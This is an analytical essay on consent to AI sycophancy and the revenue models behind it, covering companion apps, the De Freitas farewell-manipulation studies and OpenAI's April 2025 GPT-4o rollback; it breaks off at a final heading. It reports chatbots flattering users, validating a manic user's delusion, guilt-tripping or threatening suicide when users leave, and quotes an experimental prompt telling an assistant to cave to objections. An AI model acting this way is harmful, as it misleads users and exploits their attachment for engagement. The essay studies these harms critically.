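# Consent to AI flattery when the provider profits from it

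## What does it take to consent to being flattered?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT often agree with their users, praise their work and side with them in quarrels. So do companion apps such as Replika, which companies sell mainly as artificial friends or partners. Researchers call this sycophancy when the agreement or praise goes further than the facts or the user's conduct warrant. Many people enjoy it, and the companies gain when people keep using the product. Two episodes drew wide attention to the subject. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", as the company put it in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic roleplay from its app, which distressed many users. Both raise the question of whether a person who wants such treatment can freely agree to it, and how anyone else could tell.

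Dana is an invented user who runs a small catering firm and pays a monthly fee for a general-purpose chatbot. In the past year her father has died and she has fallen out with her sister over the funeral. She is now thinking of opening a second kitchen. One evening she finds the box for standing instructions and types "always take my side".

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an experiment on how people rate sycophantic assistants, suggests what those words could mean in practice. The experimenters told a "soft-sycophantic" assistant to lead with agreement, look for the best reasons the user may be right, and raise concerns only gently and after some affirmation. If the user objects, the assistant should treat the objection as "a strong signal to revise your position toward theirs". That rule probably matters most, because it lets Dana win any argument by repeating herself.

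### Sycophancy, flattery, validation and companionship

In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters to gain something. Nearly all the dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) mention a motive. Merriam-Webster, for example, defines a sycophant as a "servile self-seeking flatterer". A chatbot has no career to advance, and *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes AI sycophancy to training data, the objectives that developers optimise, and design choices that favour agreement over accuracy.

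Technical definitions are therefore based on the answers and leave out motive. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* counts an output as sycophantic if it affirms the user's stated belief regardless of correctness. The researchers put each question to a model with and without a wrong belief attached ("I think the answer is X") and look for answers that change from right to wrong. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement with a user's false claim as sycophantic only if the model gives the true answer when nobody has expressed a view, which excludes mistakes it would make anyway.

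*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, which is whether the model adopts the user's position, from praise, which is how highly it rates the position, the work or the person. In her instruction, Dana asked only for agreement, but she may get praise as well.

Flattery is praise or agreement that someone gives because it pleases, whether or not the other person deserves it. *Flattery* (Eylon and Heyd, 2008), one of the few modern philosophical treatments of the subject, points out that even a true compliment can be flattery. The flatterer would have said the same thing had it been false, so the compliment conveys no knowledge. Suppose Dana's slow-cooked lamb is excellent and the chatbot says so. The praise is not sycophantic, because it is accurate, but under her standing instruction the chatbot would have praised a poor dish in the same words. Praise is evidence of quality only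 to the extent that P(praise | good dish) exceeds P(praise | bad dish). If her instruction brings both close to 1, even deserved praise should leave Dana about as confident in her lamb as she was before.

Validation means affirming a person's feelings, views or actions, and it can be entirely appropriate. Dana writes that she feels guilty about missing her father's last call. The chatbot replies that such guilt is common among the bereaved and that missing a call is not the same as abandoning someone, which is both comforting and true. If she then writes that her sister killed him by choosing the wrong hospital, and the chatbot agrees without evidence, the validation has become sycophancy. The plan for the second kitchen is a simpler case. The chatbot calls it bold and well judged, even though the rent would exceed everything the first kitchen earns. This false praise is both sycophancy and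 flattery.

Companionship is a continuing relationship in which the user treats the system as a friend or partner. It does not have to involve flattery. In *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, a study of YouTube comments on AI intimacy, one commenter valued a husband who disagrees and would not want a relationship that "validated everything for me 24/7". Sycophancy is more common, though, when the conversation is personal. According to 2026 results quoted by the developer Simon Willison, Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic counted praise "proportional to the merit of ideas" as one sign that sycophancy was absent, which is close to the standard that Dana has switched off.

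### Liking, preferring, choosing and consenting

Dana likes the answers, in that reading them makes her feel better. She also prefers this chatbot to a blunter rival, which she could do without liking either very much. She chooses it every month by letting her subscription renew, although people also renew out of habit or because they forgot the date.

Consent differs from liking because it changes what somebody else may do. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* opens with the usual view that competent adults can, by consenting, permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights. A patient can consent to a root canal that she dislikes. A user can like an answer and click the thumbs-up without authorising anything. Some users draw this distinction themselves. When OpenAI began moving people from GPT-4o to its newer GPT-5, members of a campaign to keep the old model told Nolan (2025),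 in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*, that they worried about the switch happening "without consent or notification". They had chosen the product, but they did not think that choice settled what the company was allowed to do with it.

A single compliment does not seem to need consent, since it violates nobody's rights. But Eylon and Heyd class flattery as an act of deception designed to win someone over, and people normally need permission to deceive someone. An accountant who told Dana the second kitchen was a fine idea while privately thinking it hopeless would wrong her, unless she had somehow agreed to that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, demanding forms of consent tend to be necessary the riskier an intervention is, the more it bears on critical life choices, and "the more conflicted and unsupervised the practitioner". Those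 criteria come from medicine, where the standard case is a physical intervention on someone's body, and they do not automatically apply to conversation. Still, a year of agreeing with someone about a bereavement, a sister and a lease is much more serious than a single compliment.

According to the same encyclopedia, a person who consents always consents to someone else's doing something *under a certain description*. Dana was thinking of her sister when she typed the instruction. It is far from clear that she also authorised the chatbot to endorse her spreadsheet, and the settings box included no question about that.

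### What the standard conditions ask of Dana

In the literature on medicine and research, consent is valid when a competent person with adequate information agrees voluntarily. Each of these conditions is harder for Dana to meet than it looks.

**Competence.** The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* treats competence as the ability to make a particular decision, so a person can have it for one matter and lack it for another. Dana can run a business and sign contracts, and her grief doesn't make her incompetent to adjust a chatbot. But a standing instruction stays in force, so if she later becomes delusional, it will still apply when she could no longer validly give it. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* warns that a companion's affirmation can do harm when a user has delusions, thoughts of self-harm or disordered eating.

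**Information.** Courts have used three standards for what a doctor must tell a patient. The professional standard requires whatever practitioners customarily disclose, which does little for Dana unless chatbot companies have a settled custom about flattery. The reasonable-person standard requires whatever a reasonable patient would find pertinent. For Dana, that would surely include the fact that praise will no longer depend on quality, what researchers know about the effects of prolonged agreement, and the company's interest in keeping her as a user. The individual standard depends on the particular person's concerns. Dana has a lease on her desk, so she would want to know that the instruction to flatter her also affects what the chatbot says about her arithmetic.

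Disclosing something also doesn't ensure that people understand it, and almost nobody learns anything from a paragraph in the terms of service. Some effects may be impossible to grasp beforehand, such as how a year of unbroken support will affect one's tolerance for criticism. Some philosophers reply that consent can still be valid if the person knows how poorly she understands and goes ahead anyway, which seems right when the stakes are modest.

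Whether Dana's consent is valid also depends on why she lacks the information. Bioethicists generally accept a patient's consent to a treatment whose side effects are not yet known to science, but not if the doctor knows the side effects and doesn't disclose them. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), a list of open questions by three former US consumer-protection officials, asks whether companies have compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic behaviour to measure the effect on retention, and what they found. If a company has such results and withholds them, Dana is in the same position as the patient whose doctor withheld the side effects, and the company is at fault for her ignorance.

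**Voluntariness.** Nobody threatens Dana, so she isn't coerced. Ethicists also worry about undue inducement, an offer so alluring that it clouds judgement, but philosophers who have examined the notion tend to think it is less common than feared. A more promising objection is that Dana's consent is involuntary if she has no decent alternative, perhaps because she has had nobody else to talk to since she quarrelled with her sister. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of "no choice" cases gives reason for caution. A very sick rich woman may have no decent alternative to an unpleasant life-saving drug, yet nobody thinks her consent is worthless. One proposed revision is that consent fails only when the offer itself unfairly narrows the person's options. By that test, Dana's loneliness doesn't invalidate her consent, but a chatbot that encouraged her to break with her remaining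 friends would start to. Theories of autonomous preference address the further problem of whether her wish for support is her own if the company helped to form it.

### The puzzle of knowing consent

Even if Dana meets all of these conditions, a difficulty remains that is peculiar to flattery. Eylon and Heyd hold that flattery succeeds only if the person on the receiving end believes the compliment to be honest. Put that beside the information condition:

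1. Flattery works on Dana only if she takes the praise to be honest.
2. Dana consents validly only if she knows that the praise is not honest.
3. So if her consent is valid the flattery does not work, and if the flattery works her consent is not valid.

The argument's first premise is too strong. Eylon and Heyd themselves discuss people who see through flattery and enjoy it anyway. They call such cases parasitic, because the pleasure comes from being important enough to flatter or from a little real admiration in the compliment. Neither source helps Dana much, since her chatbot would side with any subscriber who typed the same words. The experimental evidence helps her more. Du and colleagues cite studies in which flattery from a computer produced good feelings and better evaluations even when people recognised that it was insincere or inaccurate.

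Those studies support the claim that the pleasure survives. But flattery can also raise a person's estimate of herself or her plans, and knowledge ought to make a difference to that. If Dana knows that the praise is automatic, she should give it no weight. If her confidence in the second kitchen rises anyway, the flattery is working against her judgement, and knowing about it has not protected her. Eylon and Heyd recall the conspirator in *Julius Caesar* who boasts that Caesar is most flattered when told that he hates flatterers. A chatbot that told Dana she was too shrewd to fall for empty praise would be doing much the same.

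Dana could also consent in general terms, knowing that her chatbot is partial but not whether any given answer is inflated. People do consent to deception on these terms. People at a magic show know that the conjuror will deceive them but not how, and they would feel cheated if they knew. But a magic trick doesn't affect the decisions they make after the show, as an inflated answer might.

Placebos are a closer parallel from medicine. Prominent bioethicists condemn giving a patient a dummy pill and calling it a drug, because the deception defeats informed consent. That objection doesn't apply if the doctor says the pill is inert and the patient takes it and feels better anyway. Some of what Dana wants is similar. The pep talk she asks for before a difficult meeting steadies her even though she knows it is a pep talk, so it doesn't depend on a false belief.

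Enjoying a novel requires even less ignorance. Readers grieve for characters they know never existed. Dana could treat her chatbot's loyalty the same way, as a story in which she has an unfailing ally. But the story is about her own life, including a real sister and a real lease, and once she acts on its claims, she is no longer treating them as fiction.

So despite the puzzle, Dana can knowingly consent to flattery when the benefit comes from how it makes her feel, since she can know it is flattery and still benefit. But this consent can't cover answers she relies on as information, because she would be asking for an assessment and a guarantee that it will be favorable, and no provider can supply both.

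Dana might reply that she is entitled to be deceived if she asks for it, like a patient who tells her doctor to lie if the prognosis is hopeless. Bioethicists disagree about such waivers. They usually disapprove of general permission for the doctor to do whatever he thinks fit, and are more comfortable with a waiver the patient can cancel at any time. Dana can delete her instruction, which counts in her favour, but it applies to everything she will ever type, while the patient's request covers one piece of news.

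### Valid consent and credible consent

Whether Dana's consent is *valid* depends on what she understood, what state she was in, and what pressures she was under. Other people cannot inspect those facts directly. They can ask only whether her consent is *credible*, meaning that she gave it in circumstances that provide good reason to believe it valid. In medical ethics, Faden and Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) drew a related distinction between informed consent as autonomous authorisation and as "effective" consent, which is roughly agreement that satisfies an institution's rules. Credibility differs from both, since a signed form can satisfy every rule and still give an outsider little reason to think that the patient read it.

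Consent can be valid or credible without being both. Dana may have thought about her instruction for weeks and understood it perfectly, which makes her consent valid. But others have little basis for calling it valid if the only evidence is the same line of text that another user typed in anger. Her consent would be credible but invalid if she read a clear warning and confirmed her choice a week later, all during an episode of illness that no one could have noticed.

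AI companies already let a good deal depend on what users ask for. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* says of flirtatious talk, which is off by default, that "if an adult user asks for it, they should get it". In October 2025, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a new version of ChatGPT would act like a friend only if users asked for it, and denied that this was "usage-maxxing", or optimising for engagement (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Outsiders largely have to take the company's word both that users want this and that it isn't meant to increase engagement, and the company gains if people believe it.

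Dana's case therefore raises two questions. Can a person validly consent to flattery from a company that profits from it? And how credible is the evidence of Dana's consent when it consists of clicks, renewals and return visits collected by that same company?

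## How do companies earn money from validation and companionship?

Dana's provider charges her the same monthly fee whether she writes to the chatbot twice a week or two hundred times a day. A companion app might charge her extra for a voice call or a photograph, and a free chatbot might show her ads for ovens. All of these arrangements give a provider some reason to please her, but they reward different things. Under a flat fee, a user who writes a lot can be unprofitable.

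### Subscriptions

Suppose Dana pays *p* dollars a month and sends *m* messages, each of which costs the provider *c* dollars in computing. Each month she renews with probability *r*, so on average she stays for 1/(1 − *r*) months. Ignoring other costs, the provider can expect to make this much from her in total:

(*p* − *cm*) / (1 − *r*)

In a hypothetical example, Dana pays $20 a month, sends 300 messages that each cost the provider a cent, and has a 90% chance of renewing each month. The provider makes $17 a month for an average of ten months, or $170. If she doubles her messages and nothing else changes, the total drops to $140. But if whatever makes her send more messages also raises her chance of renewing to 95%, she stays for an average of twenty months and the total rises to $280. A provider that charges a flat subscription therefore gains from heavy use only to the extent that it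 leads to renewal, and its most profitable subscriber would be someone who renews reliably but sends few messages.

Validation can be part of what people pay for. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. One woman turned to her companion more often because she could count on it to take her side against her boyfriend. A man thought his $40 was well spent because his companion, which claimed to be autistic like him, seemed to understand his trouble with his family. These few recollections can't show how common this is.

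Honesty can bring renewals too. If the chatbot talks Dana out of a ruinous lease, she has every reason to keep paying. In *Cruel companionship*, a critique of the companion industry, Muldoon and Parke (2025) accept that the interests of companies and users partly coincide. They think those interests conflict when deeper attachment keeps people using an app at the expense of their wellbeing. They call this the "engagement-wellbeing paradox", because a company can profit from prolonging the loneliness it claims to relieve. Their argument is based on incentives, and they don't measure how often this happens. Still, the honest chatbot does seem to be at a disadvantage, because Dana enjoys being agreed with right away, while a bad lease costs her money a year later, when she may well blame the landlord instead of the chatbot.

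Computing costs, however, give providers a reason to limit use. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about three cents in subscriptions for each hour people spend on them. An extra hour from an existing subscriber adds to computing costs but not to subscription income. A provider can respond by limiting messages or using a cheaper model. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) evaluated five popular companion apps and found that the quality of their text and images was far below the best available. They wrote that a link to cost-saving would be unsurprising, but this is a guess because they had no access to the companies' accounts.

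### Paid features

Most companion apps let people start for free and then charge for extras. According to Muldoon and Parke, these include romantic or sexual content, a richer personality and better conversation. This gives the provider a reason to deepen the user's attachment before offering the upgrade.

In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues followed a script through Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky, from creating an account to cancelling a subscription, and recorded in detail how the apps sell to users. All five had their own virtual currency, which obscures how much real money a person is spending and tends to leave a small balance that tempts them back. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users some of this currency for their first visit each day. Linky put the reward on the subscription screen, so anyone who collected it would probably see the subscription offer daily. Replika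 showed the companion's avatar in the background of its subscription screens, and the avatar reacted warmly when the user bought things for it. In Paradot, users who clicked to see the "memories" their companion had formed were asked to upgrade.

A company can sell paid features by producing a strong feeling at the moment of purchase, even if the feeling doesn't last. In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) describes how the researcher Claire Boine tried Replika in its friendship mode. Three minutes and sixteen messages after she downloaded it, the companion wrote that it missed her and offered a selfie. The picture was blurred and sexually suggestive, and she would have had to subscribe to see it clearly. Boine had asked for a friend, so the offer can hardly have been a response to her stated preference. But if she had paid, the company's records would have shown her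 as a user who chose romantic content.

### Advertising

OpenAI launched advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, it was earning ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The platform had 20,000 advertisers in late August. By October it had more than 100,000, as The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported, and the ads had reached more than 80 countries. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, so the August figure comes to less than a dollar a year per user, compared with $240 from someone who pays $20 a month. That average includes people who saw no ads, and the business was growing fast.

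Advertising can give a company a reason to encourage long chats, which would only add to its costs under a flat fee. If each message brings in *a* dollars from advertisers and costs *c* dollars to provide, a free user who sends *m* messages a month earns the company (*a* − *c*)*m* a month, so every further message adds to profit once *a* exceeds *c*. Ark Invest estimated that advertising like that on social media could raise companion apps' income per hour fivefold, to about fifteen cents.

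Advertising revenue depends on what people reveal as well as how long they stay. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how OpenAI's advertising system uses a language model to work out what a person wants over several turns of conversation, then holds an auction among advertisers. Suppose Dana moved to a free chatbot with a system like this. Three minutes about the size, budget and opening date of the second kitchen would be far more useful for choosing advertisements than an hour about her father. Advertisers are also getting better at telling the difference, since OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced more tools for measuring what an advertisement achieves. As those tools improve, advertisers have less reason to pay for time when nobody is thinking of buying anything.

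A company can earn advertising money from conversations even if it shows no advertisements in them. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use what people tell its AI assistant to personalise the advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram.

When OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026, it said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it did not optimise for time spent in the product. Anthropic said in February that Claude would remain free of advertising, which removes that source of income and whatever behaviour it would have rewarded. Neither promise removes the incentive to get users to renew their subscriptions, and a company could keep both while still training its model on users' approval.

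Figueroa found that companion apps had not yet fully built advertising into their conversations, although general-purpose chatbots had begun to experiment with it. Some companion apps do show ordinary advertisements. Rauh and colleagues had to watch a full-screen video advertisement every time they opened a chat in HiWaifu. Such advertisements are easy to tell apart from a companion's advice.

Figueroa worries more about promotion in the companion's own voice. A user confides that she feels ugly, and the companion sympathises and then recommends a cream that its provider has been paid to promote. Even if everything it says about the cream is true, Figueroa thinks the user is wronged, because someone who came for reassurance doesn't expect a sales pitch and so doesn't judge it as one. Figueroa would prohibit such promotion when it is undisclosed. European consumer law partly supports this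 proposal, because it treats hiding a commercial purpose as misleading where this is likely to change what a consumer decides. The case for banning hidden promotion seems strong. But a clear label would not remove the incentive to draw out the user's confession, since the provider could still earn more from a labelled advertisement if she had first explained what she disliked about her face.

### Investment

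A company with patient investors can lose money on its users for years, as long as the number of users keeps rising. When Character.AI pitched investors for $150 million in 2023, it did not rule out earning money later from brand partnerships and embedded advertising, according to Muldoon and Parke. Growth can therefore help a company raise money even when its users cost more in computing than they pay and it has not decided how to charge for the service. This also gives apps a reason to recruit through their users. Paradot and HiWaifu both paid people in virtual currency for inviting friends.

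### What happens when a user says goodbye

If a provider gains from keeping users, the effect might show when they try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked that people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of real conversations, 11% to 23% contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

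They then tested six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative. In some replies, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon or hinted at something the user would miss. In others, it implied that it would suffer, pressed for an answer, ignored the farewell or described holding the user back by force.

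| App | Manipulative replies | Carried advertisements | Sold paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No | Yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The average for the five apps other than Flourish is 37.4%. The abstract gives 43% and calls the farewells "real", although GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversations. The table can't show whether advertising causes clinginess, because six products are too few to separate its effect from everything else that differs between them. PolyBuzz and Talkie both carried advertisements, but so did Chai, which had the lowest share of the five commercial apps.

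Manipulative replies to a farewell kept people in the chat longer in an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. They had 1,161 American adults talk for fifteen minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. Those who got the neutral goodbye stayed 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. Those who got "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The averages for the other four replies ranged from 42 to 63 seconds.

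Curiosity explained part of the increase when Jessie hinted at something unsaid, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five manipulative replies. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing. In three quarters of them, the person said again that they were leaving, and many were just being polite. One participant, whose Jessie expressed fear of being left alone, reassured it, "You have been more than enough." A company that counted only messages would record all of this as engagement.

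The experiment doesn't show how well the replies work on people who have decided for themselves to leave, because participants were instructed to say goodbye and picked their farewell from a list of three. The extra time was about a minute in a single session, and nobody measured whether people came back the next day or renewed a subscription.

A later experiment in the same paper bears more directly on renewal. Another 1,137 people read one of the replies, presented as coming from an invented app, and rated on a 100-point scale how inclined they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 when the companion grabbed the user by the arm, 70 when it pleaded "I exist solely for you", and 43 when it hinted that it had one more thing to say. A subscription business would therefore have good reason to avoid grabbing and pleading, which prolong the chat a little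 but annoy customers. The hint is more worrying because it kept people chatting longest without making them more inclined to leave.

### Romances that are hard to end

Participants in the Jessie experiment had known the companion for fifteen minutes, while the young adults in Chen and Hiniker's study had been in their companion relationships for one month to two years. Ten were still in them and six had ended them. Thirteen shared extracts from their chat histories, so the evidence doesn't rely only on memory.

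Some users described trouble leaving. A woman who had decided to delete Replika after an exam said that the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". A man who wanted to leave the app Kindroid went back because his companions waved and moved their mouths like living people. When another woman broke up with her companion on Character.AI, it threatened to kill itself, which frightened her so much that she was afraid to try another AI relationship.

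More often, the companions discouraged users from leaving long before they said they wanted to. They ended nearly every message with another question. One repeatedly asked a woman whether she really loved it. When a student said he was tired of studying, another replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Responses like these can make leaving feel like a betrayal. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) reports that Replika users have described guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion.

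The clearest link to money came from a 23-year-old woman whose companion would angrily block her during arguments, so she had to win it back. She had a fixed number of free messages a day. "But when you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast", she said, and then she had to pay. A limit on free messages is a reasonable way to control computing costs, but when the companion picks quarrels, it also means that users pay to make up with it.

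Chen and Hiniker conclude that the companions "are designed to hold on tightly to their users". Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that companions on several platforms behaved in ways that made them hard to leave. The sixteen participants were volunteers, some of whom had posted publicly about their relationships, so the study can't show how typical this is. The company also may not have written the worst lines. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, modelling it on a book character with a mental illness.

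### Design and intent

It is unclear whether companies deliberately designed companions to beg users not to leave. De Freitas and colleagues sometimes write as if companies did, and say that some platforms "actively exploit" the social pressure around farewells. But at the end of the paper they leave open whether the replies come from the model's training, developers' instructions or some side effect of fine-tuning, and whether designers know how common they are. Knox and colleagues list commercial incentives and the pursuit of engagement among the possible causes of harmful traits in companions. They also list training data, and fiction has many lovers who beg their partners to stay. Some replies may also reflect how users wrote the characters, since De Freitas and colleagues picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and some of these may have been described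 as possessive.

The mix of replies is some evidence against careful planning. Pleas that the companion would suffer did the least to prolong conversations in the Jessie experiment, and they put many people off. Yet they made up 21% of the manipulative replies in the audit, while hints of something unsaid, which were far more effective, made up 16%. A company that had tested its farewells for profit would probably have chosen a different mix. This isn't conclusive, because a user who has loved a companion for a year may be touched by a plea that a stranger finds creepy.

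Even so, Flourish's clean record is the best reason to hold companies responsible. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of humanlike chatbots, takes this record as a sign that manipulation is "a design choice rather than an unavoidable feature" of AI companionship.

Flourish shows that a company can build a companion that lets users leave. It doesn't show that the other companies chose to make leaving harder, and Flourish differs from them in several ways. It is a wellness app, it sold no extras, and its owner is a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose.

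Intent also matters less once a company knows what its product does. Rauh and colleagues use a definition of manipulative design, or "dark patterns", based on whether an interface benefits the designer at the user's expense, whatever the designer's purpose. Three months after the goodbye study appeared in August 2025, they told Nomi's companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. It replied "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss them deeply. One message is little evidence of how often this happens, but a provider that has read the research and leaves such replies in place can no longer call them an accident. Finding out whether companies planned them would require access to their instructions to their models, their training targets and their tests of what keeps people subscribed.

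## What did the GPT-4o update of April 2025 show about user approval?

Outsiders know something about both the training targets and the tests for one ChatGPT update. OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in April 2025, withdrew it within days and published two explanations. Employees later described the decision to reporters. GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

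### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users complained almost at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for The New York Times, that one user, as a joke, asked ChatGPT about opening a café that served soggy cereal, and it replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

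OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a provider gives a model before the user types anything. Changing the prompt can quickly alter a model's manner, but it doesn't undo any training. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### How thumbs-ups changed the model

After an OpenAI chat model has learned from a large body of text, the company fine-tunes it on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, a scoring system rates the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much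 each signal counts.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model can answer the question about the cereal café honestly or flatteringly. The primary signal gives the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering answer 0.6, while users' clicks give them 0.4 and 0.9. If clicks make up a share *w* of the total, the scores are:

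Honest: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w*

Flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*

The flattering answer wins once *w* exceeds about 29%. Suppose the developers set *w* at 25%, but also add new data that happens to raise the flattering answer's primary score from 0.6 to 0.65.

| Version of the training | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Clicks added | 0.70 | 0.68 |
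| New data only | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Both changes | 0.70 | 0.71 |

With either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher, so a developer who tested the changes one at a time would see no problem. With both, the flattering answer scores slightly higher, and training that repeats this comparison over many prompts can turn that small advantage into consistent flattery.

OpenAI defends its use of clicks by saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which seems right. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret. If Dana clicks it when the chatbot praises her plan for a second kitchen, she records how the praise feels that evening. She can't yet know how the lease will work out, because she hasn't signed it. Her click may also help train a model that answers millions of people who never asked anyone to take their side, and she can't consent to flattery for them, even if the click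 could count as her own consent.

The April update increased the influence of users' approval, which had already shaped GPT-4o. Researchers had shown ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on the users' choices, according to a Wall Street Journal report that To Vima carried in February 2026.

### Why OpenAI released it

Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran it through fixed sets of test prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. These "offline" evaluations generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and a few high-stakes subjects such as suicide, so a model that was too nice to ordinary people could pass them.

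The company then ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

Expert testers, who knew OpenAI's rules for model behaviour well and spent time talking to each new version, were less happy. Some said that this one "felt" slightly off. But nobody had explicitly asked them to check for sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but it had no evaluation that measured it before a release.

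So the company had to choose between trusting favourable numbers and trusting a feeling that something was wrong with the model. It released the model because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and a week later it called the release "the wrong call".

Users would probably like the new model whether it had become more helpful or had begun to flatter them, so their approval in the A/B test couldn't show which had happened. The testers' unease was weak evidence, but it did bear on that question. Still, releasing the update may have looked sensible at the time, since a company can't hold back every update that strikes someone as odd.

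OpenAI said that behaviour and personality problems could now block a release even when the A/B test results looked good, that it would test for sycophancy beforehand, and that it would give some updates to volunteers first. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

### What employees and lawsuits added

OpenAI didn't say in its explanations which patterns of use had looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported this detail after they and their colleagues at the Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. The company had made several versions of the update, and the one that did best in the A/B test was called HH internally. Four employees told them that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI had tracked how often people used ChatGPT since early 2023, and by April 2025 the share who returned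 each day or week had become an important measure of success.

Nobody has published how much HH raised the return rate. Even with that figure, we couldn't attribute the increase to flattery, because HH differed from its predecessor in other ways. Still, the reporting establishes that the "positive signals" included users returning, which is how OpenAI makes money.

The Times report also makes the internal warning sound sharper than OpenAI's account does. A member of Model Behavior, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Some of the Times's sources spoke anonymously and after the update had become an embarrassment, so they may have remembered their warnings as clearer than they were. The difference matters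 because OpenAI released the update knowing about the problem if its testers had named it, but not if they had only a vague feeling.

In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and called ChatGPT's sycophancy "a design feature". Eight more states sued in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how the states present sycophancy as evidence that the company sought to manipulate users and make them dependent. No court has yet tested these allegations. Better evidence may come from the documents on user engagement and sycophancy that New York's attorney general subpoenaed from the company in June, as reported in Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*.

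One user's case shows why a rising return rate can mislead. According to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), Lines at first used ChatGPT once or twice a month, for things like meal plans. In 2024 he subscribed and began returning several times a week. By March 2025 he was in a manic episode and told GPT-4o that he believed he was Jesus Christ. When he said he worried that this was a delusion, it told him that doubt was "part of the journey". He attempted suicide later that month. For most of that time, a company that measured satisfaction only by visits and payments would have concluded that Lines was increasingly satisfied.

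The complaint quotes OpenAI describing GPT-4o's answers as disingenuous, but OpenAI was referring to the April update, which came out about four weeks after the suicide attempt. If the transcripts are accurate, they suggest the problem existed before HH. OpenAI has contested similar claims, including in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported OpenAI's response that ChatGPT had not caused his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

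### The model people mourned

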